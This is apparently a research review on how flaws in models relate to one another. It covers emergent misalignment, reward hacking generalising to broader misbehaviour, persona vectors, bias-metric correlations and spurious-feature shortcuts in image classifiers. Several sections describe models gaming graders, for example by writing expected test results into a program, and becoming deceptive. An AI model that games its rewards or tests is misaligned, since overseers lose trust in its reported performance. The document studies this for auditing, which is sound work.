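A raised misalignment score doesn't always mean that a model learned something malicious. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes two models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, one on aesthetic preferences and the other on scatological ones. The researchers sampled 1,200 answers to eight open questions from each model. The judge rated 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.9%) from the aesthetic model as misaligned, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) from the scatological model. An earlier experiment with deliberately insecure code had produced a rate of 4.0%. Low rates like these may reflect unusual training of any kind, or questions and judges that detect oddness rather than misalignment.

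The misalignment also varies from question to question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model's internal representation of each test question with the average for the harmful training data. The closer the two were, the worse the answer tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activations before harmful training could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. An auditor who knows what the harmful training looked like should therefore start with situations that resemble it.

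*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Some models misbehaved at similar overall rates but in very different ways. So even an auditor who knew that a bias came from emergent misalignment would still have to test for deception separately.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

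Reward hacking is a more likely route to broad misbehaviour than training on insecure code or racist answers, which few developers would do on purpose. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's production training environments generalised to other misaligned behaviour.

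*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced this effect in a simple open-source environment, averaging four or five separate training runs for each condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment when the researchers took no precautions. Misalignment was lower when they trained in an environment robust against hacking, which suggests that the hacking, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase.

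Misalignment also fell with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is following instructions when it hacks. The same hack causes less misalignment when it is permitted, which suggests that its context in training affects what else the model learns from it. The researchers then tried to get this protection by fine-tuning on invented documents, much as Anthropic had taught its model about reward-model errors. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had accepted the documents' message, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

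A demographic bias could enter a model in a similar way. If the graders of a hiring assistant slightly prefer evaluations that mark down disabled applicants, the assistant can raise its score by marking them down. It might learn only that habit, or it might learn to look for whatever graders reward. The experiments with reward hacking make the second possibility worth testing, but they don't show how often a small demographic preference would have this effect.

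### Shared internal directions

One explanation for the spread is that a model represents character traits as directions in its activations, and that several kinds of misbehaviour share a direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers extract such directions, which they call persona vectors. They start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect answers that show it and answers that do not. The persona vector is

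*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

During use, they can add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations move along *v* during a conversation or a training run. If training on bad medical advice pushes a model along a direction that also produces deception, the model will become more deceptive even though the training data contained no examples of deception.

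Some experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews one in which removing a single direction at every layer reduced a model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the direction from only fine-tuning's changes to the weights reduced them only to 13%. The fine-tuned weights seem to have pushed the model along the direction mostly indirectly, through later layers. The researchers who ran the experiment also cautioned that misalignment could involve more than one direction.

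*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different harmful dataset. Of the five attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment, three were in the same places in every version. Activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

Within each set of experiments, all the models started from the same original model, so the similarities may not extend to models that started from a different one. This matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether several flaws in one model are connected. The more serious problem for her is that Li, Dai and colleagues found no general misalignment direction that transferred between different misaligned models. They concluded that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. A direction taken from a published model may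 therefore be useless for testing a commercial one.

Gulati and Raval steered the model they had trained on racist answers by subtracting the average difference between its activations and the original model's. This lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, while adding the difference raised it to 79.2. But the difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed on average, including any change of style, so the result doesn't show that racism and other misbehaviour share a direction in the model's activations.

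The hiring results are also hard to reconcile with a single direction for prejudice. Training that increased the penalty for disability shifted the results in favour of female and Black candidates, when a single direction should have made it hurt them too.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its applications

Before asking whether bias predicts deception, it is worth asking whether one measure of bias predicts another. Much of the early research measured associations inside a model. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. For a word *w*, such as "engineer", it calculates

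association = (mean similarity of *w* to male words) − (mean similarity of *w* to female words)

and compares the result for one set of words, such as careers, with the result for another, such as family words. This is an intrinsic measure. An extrinsic measure tests an application, for example by its fairness gap between men and women.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the connection across several tasks and languages in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They found positive correlations between WEAT and application bias only in very restricted settings, and no correlation or a negative one in many other cases. They advised researchers not to rely on such measures to judge a model's bias.

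Later studies showed that the result depends on the measure and the task. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models at predicting people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT tracked the bias in this task closely, while CrowS-Pairs, a popular test of stereotyped sentences, tracked it less closely. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured intrinsic bias on different data from the application test, and the correlation almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025).

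Some of the disagreement arose because the two measures covered different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues using the same words in both measures. WEAT scores then predicted bias moderately to very well when the task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, but hardly at all when it was to detect hate speech. Even when WEAT scores showed no bias, the pronoun task still had a gap of about 0.1 in its accuracy score.

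These studies used word embeddings and older language models, but the problem has persisted. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that a model's associations between groups and social status do not reliably predict biased decisions. A model can encode an association without relying on it to make decisions. An auditor who has found only an internal association should therefore confirm that it affects the hiring decisions before she draws conclusions about the model's character.

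### Whether biased models score worse on other tests

If flaws cluster in language models as they do in software modules, models with more demographic bias should also do worse on tests of honesty, safety and accuracy. One reason to doubt this is that preference training can reduce one flaw while increasing another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured how this training affected toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not improve all five, and it often made a model worse on some of them.

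Comparisons across many models should be more informative, but they depend on bias tests that often disagree. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests of safety and capability. Rankings on different bias tests often correlated weakly, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. A model's rank for gender bias on one test predicted its rank for racial bias on the same test better than it predicted its rank for gender bias on another.

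Some bias tests may mainly measure reasoning ability. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. In one of its questions, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning tests was on average 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and other bias tests.

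In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts people's incomes from attributes that include race and sex, and differences between groups lower its score. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality can score worse. A poor bias score may therefore go with either less or more knowledge, depending on the test.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors behind eight safety tests taken by up to 192 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three explained 77%. The factors for truthfulness and for how strictly a model refuses harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.01. None of the eight tests measured demographic bias, but the result shows that two central parts of safe behaviour need not be correlated.

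Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, did include bias, along with hallucination (stating false or unsupported things as fact) and seven other measures, for 121 models. Privacy was nearly unrelated to most of the other measures. From the published scores of the 20 top-ranked models, one can calculate the correlation between fairness and each of three others:

| Measure compared with fairness | Correlation among the top 20 |
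|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 0.1 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round safety training) | 0.0 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 0.3 |

With 20 models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. Selecting the top 20 also pushes them down, because a model with a poor fairness score gets in only if it does well on other measures.

None of these studies settles whether biased models are generally less safe. Noisy tests can hide a real link, since the correlation one observes is roughly

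observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects the trait itself. With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, researchers would observe only about 0.2. General ability can also create a link where none exists, because a model that reasons well may do better on BBQ and on tests of factual accuracy without being any less prejudiced. A convincing study would need several bias tests that agree with each other and a way to allow for general ability.

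### What the hiring bias suggests

Demographic bias is common in language models, so finding it in the hiring model is only weak evidence about whether the model is deceptive. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of deployed models have learned to exploit their graders' errors, and that an audit finds a demographic bias in 60% of these and 50% of the rest. Finding a bias in the hiring model would then raise the probability that it has learned to exploit such errors from 10% to only about 12%.

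Evidence about the cause could change this estimate much more. The auditor might tell the model in some prompts that graders prefer applicants without disabilities, and in others that they do not. If the penalty follows the stated preference, pleasing graders may be the cause. If this pattern appears in 40% of exploiters and 2% of other models, finding it would raise the initial 10% probability to 69%. She should next test whether the model exploits other errors in scoring, and whether it gives honest reasons for its decisions. A model that obeys any preference in its prompt would show the same pattern in her first test, so she should also include the preferences of some people who do not grade it.

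The evidence is more indirect for unsafe actions. The model trained on racist answers gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but Gulati and Raval did not test what it would do with access to files or the internet. If the hiring model can send emails or change records, the auditor needs to test those actions directly, regardless of what she has found about its bias.

The bias is also a poor guide to factual reliability, since the correlation between fairness and avoiding hallucination is only 0.1. That gives little support to the guess, based on the bias's likely cause, that the model has other false beliefs. Still, if it absorbed a stereotype about disabled workers from its training text, it may have absorbed other popular misconceptions too, and those about work and health would be sensible to check first.

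## Whether reliance on a spurious feature predicts failure when the data change

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag, and a hospital in another state wants to use the classifier. Her finding might predict poor performance there for two reasons. The tag may no longer correlate with the same diagnosis, in which case the shortcut will fail. Or the reliance may be a sign that the model is fragile and will do badly with a new scanner or a different mix of patients, even if those changes have nothing to do with tags. There is good evidence for the first prediction, provided the auditor knows how the correlation will change, but only weak evidence for the second.

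### The cost of a broken correlation

Let agreement, *a*, be the share of X-rays on which the tag suggests the right diagnosis. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of the X-rays where tag and diagnosis agree and on 60% of those where they conflict. Then

accuracy = *a* · 98% + (1 − *a*) · 60%

| Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in the training data | 96.1% |
| 50%, where the tag is no better than a coin toss | 79.0% |
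| 10%, where the tag usually misleads | 63.8% |

The loss in accuracy is the gap between the two accuracies multiplied by the fall in agreement. If agreement falls from 95% to 50%, accuracy drops by 38 × 0.45 = 17.1 percentage points, and if it falls to 10%, accuracy drops by 38 × 0.85 = 32.3 points.

Reliance alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the loss. At a hospital with 90% agreement, this classifier would lose only 1.9 points. Another classifier with a gap of 10 points would lose 8.5 if agreement fell to 10%. If agreement rose to 99%, the first classifier would gain 1.5 points, because its shortcut would work more often.

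The gap also differs slightly from reliance. If swapping the tag changes 40% of the diagnoses, with 39% going from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, reliance is 40% but the gap is 38 percentage points. The auditor should measure the gap by changing the tag on the same X-rays, because if she compares different X-rays, the conflicting cases may be harder to diagnose even with the same tag.

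The size of the gap that develops in training depends partly on the strength of the feature's signal. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a fainter spurious feature caused similar failures only when exceptions to it were much rarer in the training data.

### Digits on misleading backgrounds

In his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) compared reliance on a spurious feature with the resulting failure in a controlled setting. He placed black handwritten digits on small colour photographs and gave each digit its own set of photographs, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. He varied the number of photographs per digit from 1 to 64, and the background rule was harder to learn with more photographs.

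One test kept the same background photographs but shuffled which digits they appeared behind. Hidayat measured accuracy and what he called the background-follow rate, the share of answers that named the digit originally paired with the background. With one or two photographs per digit, the networks followed the background nearly every time. With eight photographs per digit, a single small network had a follow rate of 26.9% and an accuracy of 71.3%. An ensemble that averaged the probabilities from eight such networks had a follow rate of 16.3% and an accuracy of 88.4%. With 32 or more photographs per digit, even single networks were right over 91% of the time. Accuracy on the original pairing was high throughout.

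Part of this relationship is built in, because a network that follows a misleading background usually gives a wrong answer. The follow rate also overstates reliance, because the shuffling must have left some digits on their own backgrounds, given that the ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%. If this happened to about one image in ten, as it would with random shuffling of ten digits, a network that ignored the background would still have a follow rate of about 10%.

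A second test used background photographs that the networks had never seen and that therefore suggested no digit. With four photographs per digit in training, the ensemble scored 42.1% on shuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on new ones. The networks and their reliance on backgrounds were the same in both tests, so the difference came from what replaced the original correlation, though new photographs may also be difficult for other reasons. An auditor should likewise expect a classifier to lose different amounts of accuracy at a hospital whose tags mislead it and at one that uses no tags.

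Accuracy also depended on the type of network. With eight photographs per digit, one larger network scored 13.0% on shuffled backgrounds, against 71.3% for the small one. Hidayat excluded some runs of the larger networks because they had failed to learn the task, and the correlation in his training data was perfect, which is rare in practice. His results support the prediction that accuracy will fall, but a hospital couldn't use them to estimate by how many points.

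### Texture bias and robustness

The second prediction treats a bias as a symptom of general fragility. The best-known version of this idea concerns texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a knife with the texture of elephant skin. People usually answered "knife", while classifiers trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant". The standard measure is

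shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture

People score about 0.96 on shape bias, and a standard ImageNet classifier scores about 0.2. Geirhos and colleagues retrained classifiers on pictures in which an artistic filter had replaced the original textures. Shape bias rose, and so did robustness on some tests, including one with noisy and blurred photographs. They concluded that increasing shape bias might improve robustness.

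Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got similar results with ordinary augmentation, which alters training images at random. They added colour distortion, blur, noise and less severe cropping one after another, then altered the images more often and trained for longer.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on ImageNet |
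|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 28.1% | 76.9% |
| Blur, noise and less cropping also added | 48.7% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations and longer training | 62.2% | 30.5% | 71.1% |

Overall, recognition of sketches improved as texture bias fell. But colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches and only a small part of the change in shape bias. Between the last two rows, shape bias rose by 13.5 points while accuracy on sketches fell slightly. The augmentation may therefore have raised shape bias and accuracy on sketches separately.

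*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) lists studies for and against a link between shape bias and robustness and performance on changed data. It concludes that no coherent theory connects them.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, ran the most direct test of whether such biases predict failure in general. They argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up the effects of bias with those of network design, so they compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. None had used data from outside ImageNet. The training methods included augmentation, newer training recipes and adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to fool the model.

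Besides shape bias, they measured two kinds of bias that concern the level of detail a model uses:

- For low-frequency bias, they removed fine detail from the test images and divided the model's accuracy on the result by its accuracy on the originals. For high-frequency bias, they kept only the fine detail.
- For the critical band, they added noise at different levels of detail to find where it disrupted recognition. They recorded the width and centre of this band and the model's peak sensitivity to noise. People use a narrow band, and most models use a wider one.

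Gavrikov and Keuper compared each measure with accuracy on four kinds of test. The first used ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet. The second used corrupted or naturally difficult photographs, and the third used sketches, cartoons and other renditions. The fourth was an adversarial attack, which calculates tiny changes to each image to make the model fail. The next table summarises the trends they describe across all 48 models.

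| Bias measure | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult photographs | Renditions | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | Strongly negative | No common trend | Moderately positive, but only without adversarial training | No common trend |
| Low-frequency bias | None | None | None | Positive |
| High-frequency bias | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Width of critical band | Strongly negative | Strongly negative | Weak | Moderately positive |
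| Centre of critical band | None | None | None | None |

The sixth measure, peak sensitivity to noise, was nearly the same for most models, so it could hardly distinguish them. No bias predicted accuracy on all four kinds of test. Models with a stronger shape bias, which makes them more like people, were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Adversarially trained models often followed a different trend from the rest. I calculated rank correlations from the published scores for shape bias and for accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. The correlation is 0.6 among the 12 models trained with augmentation and about −0.9 among the 15 adversarially trained models. An auditor who knew only a model's shape bias could not tell whether a higher bias meant higher or lower accuracy on corrupted photographs.

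Some relationships also change direction. Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack rose from 18.9% at a shape bias of 0.21 to 66.4% at 0.45, then fell to 52.6% at 0.72. The rank correlation across these models is only 0.44, although shape bias and accuracy under attack are clearly related.

Results for individual models also contradict the 2019 claim. The model trained only on pictures with artistic textures had a shape bias of 0.81, the highest of the 48. It scored 39.8% on ImageNet-C, slightly below the standard model's 41.1%, although it did better on sketches. Two augmented models had nearly the same shape bias, 0.51 and 0.52, but scored 44.4% and 59.5% on ImageNet-C.

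The study is a limited guide to models that rely on the hospital tag. Texture is a real property of an animal's coat, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily using a spurious feature. The adversarially trained models were very similar to one another, and Gavrikov and Keuper could neither prove nor rule out that the biases caused any of the differences. They warn against applying their results to medical images without new tests. Still, if a bias as thoroughly studied as texture bias doesn't predict failure in general, an auditor needs separate evidence before claiming that reliance on a tag does.

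### Accuracy on the line

In the same 48 models, plain ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the other tests much better than most of the biases did. Its rank correlation with accuracy on those tests averaged 0.79, excluding the artistic-texture test and the adversarial attack.

This fits a pattern called "accuracy on the line", which Rohan Taori, John Miller and colleagues had described in 2020 and 2021. They plotted many models' accuracy on data like the training set against their accuracy on changed data, using scales that stretch out the differences near 0% and 100%. The points lay close to a rising line, so the models that did better on data like the training set also did better on the changed data.

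On most benchmarks, models that scored higher on the ordinary test also scored higher when the data changed. Many took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. They reasoned that if models improved on the ordinary test mainly by learning shortcuts, the most accurate ones should do worst when the correlations break. On this view, a developer could dismiss an auditor's finding that a model relies on a spurious feature and choose whichever model scored highest on the ordinary test.

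But average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some cases falls. Suppose one classifier is better than another at recognising infected lungs but also relies more on hospital tags. At a new hospital, it might be 5 points more accurate on 80% of the X-rays, because it recognises infected lungs better, and 10 points less accurate on the other 20%, where the tag misleads it. Its overall accuracy would be 4 − 2 = 2 points higher, so the two classifiers would still lie on a rising line, even though the better one does worse on a fifth of the X-rays.

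### Where better models do worse

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such cases without labels for hospital tags, sex or any other suspect feature. For each task, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded each model's accuracy on data like its training set and whether it was right on each item in the changed data. OODSelect then searches the changed data for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that were more accurate on data like their training set do worst.

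Since there are far too many subsets to try them all, the method gives each item *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted items) + λ · (*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)²

*S* is the desired number of items, and the second term penalises selections of any other size. This search could by chance find a subset that is bad for only a few particular models, so the researchers used 60% of the models to choose the subset, another 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlation.

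For the X-ray task, the models were trained on four public collections to predict whether an image showed any abnormality, and the changed data came from a fifth collection. For each task, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Changed data | Items selected | Correlation, all items | Correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
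| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
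| Sketches of objects | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

On more than three quarters of the new X-rays, models with higher home accuracy tended to do worse, but the rest were enough to make the overall trend strongly positive. Elsewhere the paper gives a correlation of −0.60 for the same subset of X-rays. For a subset of 50,000, the correlation was −0.83.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions stay the same when they use rank correlations, which are less affected by a few extreme models. This is true for most of the tasks. But the rank correlation is positive for one set of tumour slides and for the sketches, so a few extreme models may have produced the negative figures there.

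Random subsets kept the positive trend, as expected. On the items that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. For X-rays, the trend also stayed negative, though its strength changed, when the researchers chose the subset using one family of network designs and tested another family on it.

The selected wildlife photographs included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones tended to show a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, as in the training data. Among the X-rays, the models with higher home accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged area around the heart. The X-ray subset also differed from the full collection in the patients' sex and race and in how often a medical device was visible.

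These differences are consistent with shortcuts but don't prove that the models relied on any particular one. Inconsistent labelling could produce the same pattern. If the fifth hospital called some borderline X-rays normal that the other four collections called abnormal, a model that had learned the original labelling convention well would score worse on those X-rays than one that had learned it badly, and OODSelect would choose those X-rays. An auditor could test this by asking radiologists to relabel a sample.

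Even with this uncertainty, a rising line is no longer a good reason to ignore a confirmed shortcut. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that some real datasets lack the rising line when researchers compare a more varied set of models, and OODSelect found subsets with a negative trend where the rising line was strong. Knowing how much a model relies on the tag may help little in predicting its average accuracy at a new hospital, but a good deal in predicting which patients it will fail.

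### Failures without a spurious correlation

A model can also fail on changed data because of a feature that never correlated with the right answer. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started with CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and performs unusually well on changed data. They trained new networks with the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each image. The new networks did about as well as CLIP on familiar data but much worse on changed data. On tests based on ImageNet, copying CLIP closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and CLIP.

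Any spurious correlations in CLIP's representation should have harmed the original and the copies about equally. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for another cause and found one in a mathematical model of a small network.

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and all the training photographs, of both animals, show daylight. Daylight gives no information about the animal. But neurons tend to specialise, and one that responds to cows will respond to almost no camels. Training changes its weight on daylight roughly in proportion to

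(*p*_cow − *p*_camel) · *z*

where *z* is the average amount of daylight in a photograph, and *p*_cow and *p*_camel are the shares of each animal's photographs that activate the neuron. If the neuron were active for both animals, the two shares would cancel and the weight would stay near zero. Because it is active almost only for cows, each round of training raises its weight on daylight along with its weight on the shape of a cow.

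Suppose these weights end up at 0.8 for daylight and 1 for shape. A cow by day produces a response of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. At night, if darkness counts as −1, the response falls to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the network may miss the cow even though its shape hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. They proved that it happens in a two-layer network with the usual kind of neuron but not in a linear one. They found the same specialisation in deep networks, and a network trained on pictures with randomly assigned red borders also learned internal features with altered colours. They did not prove that contamination causes most failures in deep networks.

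An auditor who chooses which features to test by how strongly they correlate with the diagnosis would never test one like daylight. In an X-ray collection, the equivalent might be the brightness of images from a scanner that the hospital used for both sick and healthy patients. Brightening and darkening test images would still reveal the model's dependence on brightness, because this changes the feature directly. But a low measured reliance on hospital tags does not show whether the model relies on brightness.

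### Spurious features that keep working

Some spurious features remain predictive in a new setting. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a likely example. If a new hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, a classifier that relies on drains will score well there, but it will still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Some researchers argue that a correlation that holds across settings is not spurious. This is reasonable when predicting average accuracy, because relying on such a feature does not lower it. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average is too narrow a measure. For example, a recommendation system that relies on the correlation between gender and occupation may do well on new data but still serve people in unusual occupations badly, like the hiring model trained on past decisions.

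Whether texture helps also depends on the test. In *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied frequency shortcuts, which are rules based on patterns at particular levels of detail. These shortcuts mostly matched textures, and they made models worse at recognising renditions of objects, where the textures change. Wang and colleagues concluded that current tests on changed data often fail to detect such shortcuts. Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that similar shortcuts might explain why models with a high-frequency bias did better on many of their tests, though they thought it unlikely that all these datasets contained the same shortcuts.

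Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models that answer questions about a text. Tests on changed data differed vastly in how well they estimated a model's robustness to known shortcuts. A good score at one new hospital therefore doesn't refute the auditor's finding unless the correlation is different there.

### When reliance gives a usable forecast

To forecast accuracy at the new hospital, the auditor needs to know the agreement there. She can often estimate it before anyone runs the classifier, from records of which patients had pneumonia and which tags their X-rays carry. With a sample of 200 patients and agreement near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the agreement is about 7 percentage points. Multiplying that by the gap of 0.38 gives a margin of 2.6 points around the forecast accuracy of 79%. Running the classifier on the same 200 X-rays and counting its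 errors would give a margin of almost 6 points.

The forecast is more precise only if the classifier still gets 98% of agreeing cases and 60% of conflicting ones right. Those figures could change if, for example, the new hospital has more severe cases. They could also change with the share of patients who have pneumonia, since a classifier may be better at recognising healthy lungs than infected ones. The auditor can allow for the second change by measuring accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of tag and diagnosis, then weighting the results by how common each combination is at the new hospital. If the new hospital uses tags the classifier has never seen, or no tags, neither original figure applies, so she should measure accuracy on images with the new tags or with the tags painted out.

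She should then compare the forecast with the classifier's actual results on the 200 X-rays. Suppose the classifier gets only 68% right. Accuracy has fallen 28 points from the original 96%, and the tag accounts for 17 of those points. The other 11 are too many to explain by chance, so something else about the new hospital is causing errors. She would look next at its scanners, its patients and how it labels images.

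## What removing one bias does to the others

A developer who learns that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag can try to fix this by changing the data, the training or the finished network. These repairs work in different ways, so each leaves different flaws untouched.

### The main kinds of repair

To rebalance the training images, the developer drops X-rays with common combinations of tag and diagnosis, or repeats X-rays with rare ones, until the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis. Whether this also removes other biases depends on what the developer balances. If pneumonia becomes equally common at both hospitals, all the marks that identify the hospital stop predicting the diagnosis. But if the developer balances only for whether a metal token is visible, scanner type and positioning may still predict it.

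The developer can also alter the images, for example by painting over the tag or swapping tags at random. This removes one cue but leaves every other sign of the hospital in the picture.

Group reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts. The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), sorts images into groups by label and cue and minimises the worst-group loss. After each training step, it multiplies each group's weight by

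e^(η · loss in the group)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η controls how fast they move. Pneumonia patients at the hospital where pneumonia is rare would count for more and more until the classifier stopped failing them. The method protects only the groups that someone has defined.

Another approach penalises the classifier for depending on the wrong part of an image. Someone marks the irrelevant pixels with a mask *m*, and training then minimises

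error + λ · ‖*m* × (gradient of the output with respect to the pixels)‖²

so that the output changes little when the marked pixels change. Penalties like this can go too far. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that they sometimes suppress the real features along with the spurious ones. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, report a likely example from skin-lesion photographs, in which coloured patches appear beside about half of the harmless lesions. The original form of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch.

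Erasure works on a network after training. The developer finds a direction *v* of length 1 that carries the cue in the network's activations *h*, and subtracts it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

A related repair switches off a single neuron, attention head or sparse feature by setting its output to zero. Both repairs work best when the shortcut is in one place, but it is often spread across the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image classifiers into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean images and others on images with a planted shortcut. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early blocks contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later ones mostly by forgetting the real feature. Switching off the spurious feature would not restore the real feature in those later blocks.

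### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when a network can use a second shortcut in place of the first. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car, which the network must classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background is an urban or country scene, and an urban object such as a stop sign or a country object such as a cow appears to the right of the car. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both cues help in 90.25% of the pictures and both mislead in 0.25%.

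A network with ordinary training was right on 97.6% of new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as its training pictures. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background misled it, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did. An auditor who tested one cue at a time would have found the two moderate drops but not the severe one that occurs when both cues mislead.

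The team then tested several repair methods using the background labels but not the object labels. Group DRO cut the background gap to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew to 26.9. Subsampling, which discards pictures until the background no longer predicts the type of car, eliminated the background gap but left an object gap of 36.4. With object labels instead, subsampling eliminated the object gap but left a background gap of 60.2. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

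Repairs that used both sets of labels did much better. The best, which learns a separate classifier for each combination of background and object, left gaps of 2.2 and 1.0 points for the single cues and no gap for the two together. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix from 97.6% to 89.0%.

When the network can no longer use the background, the errors that cue prevented come back. The network then learns to reduce them with other cues that agree with the label, and the object agrees 95% of the time. A similar shift occurs without a repair. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

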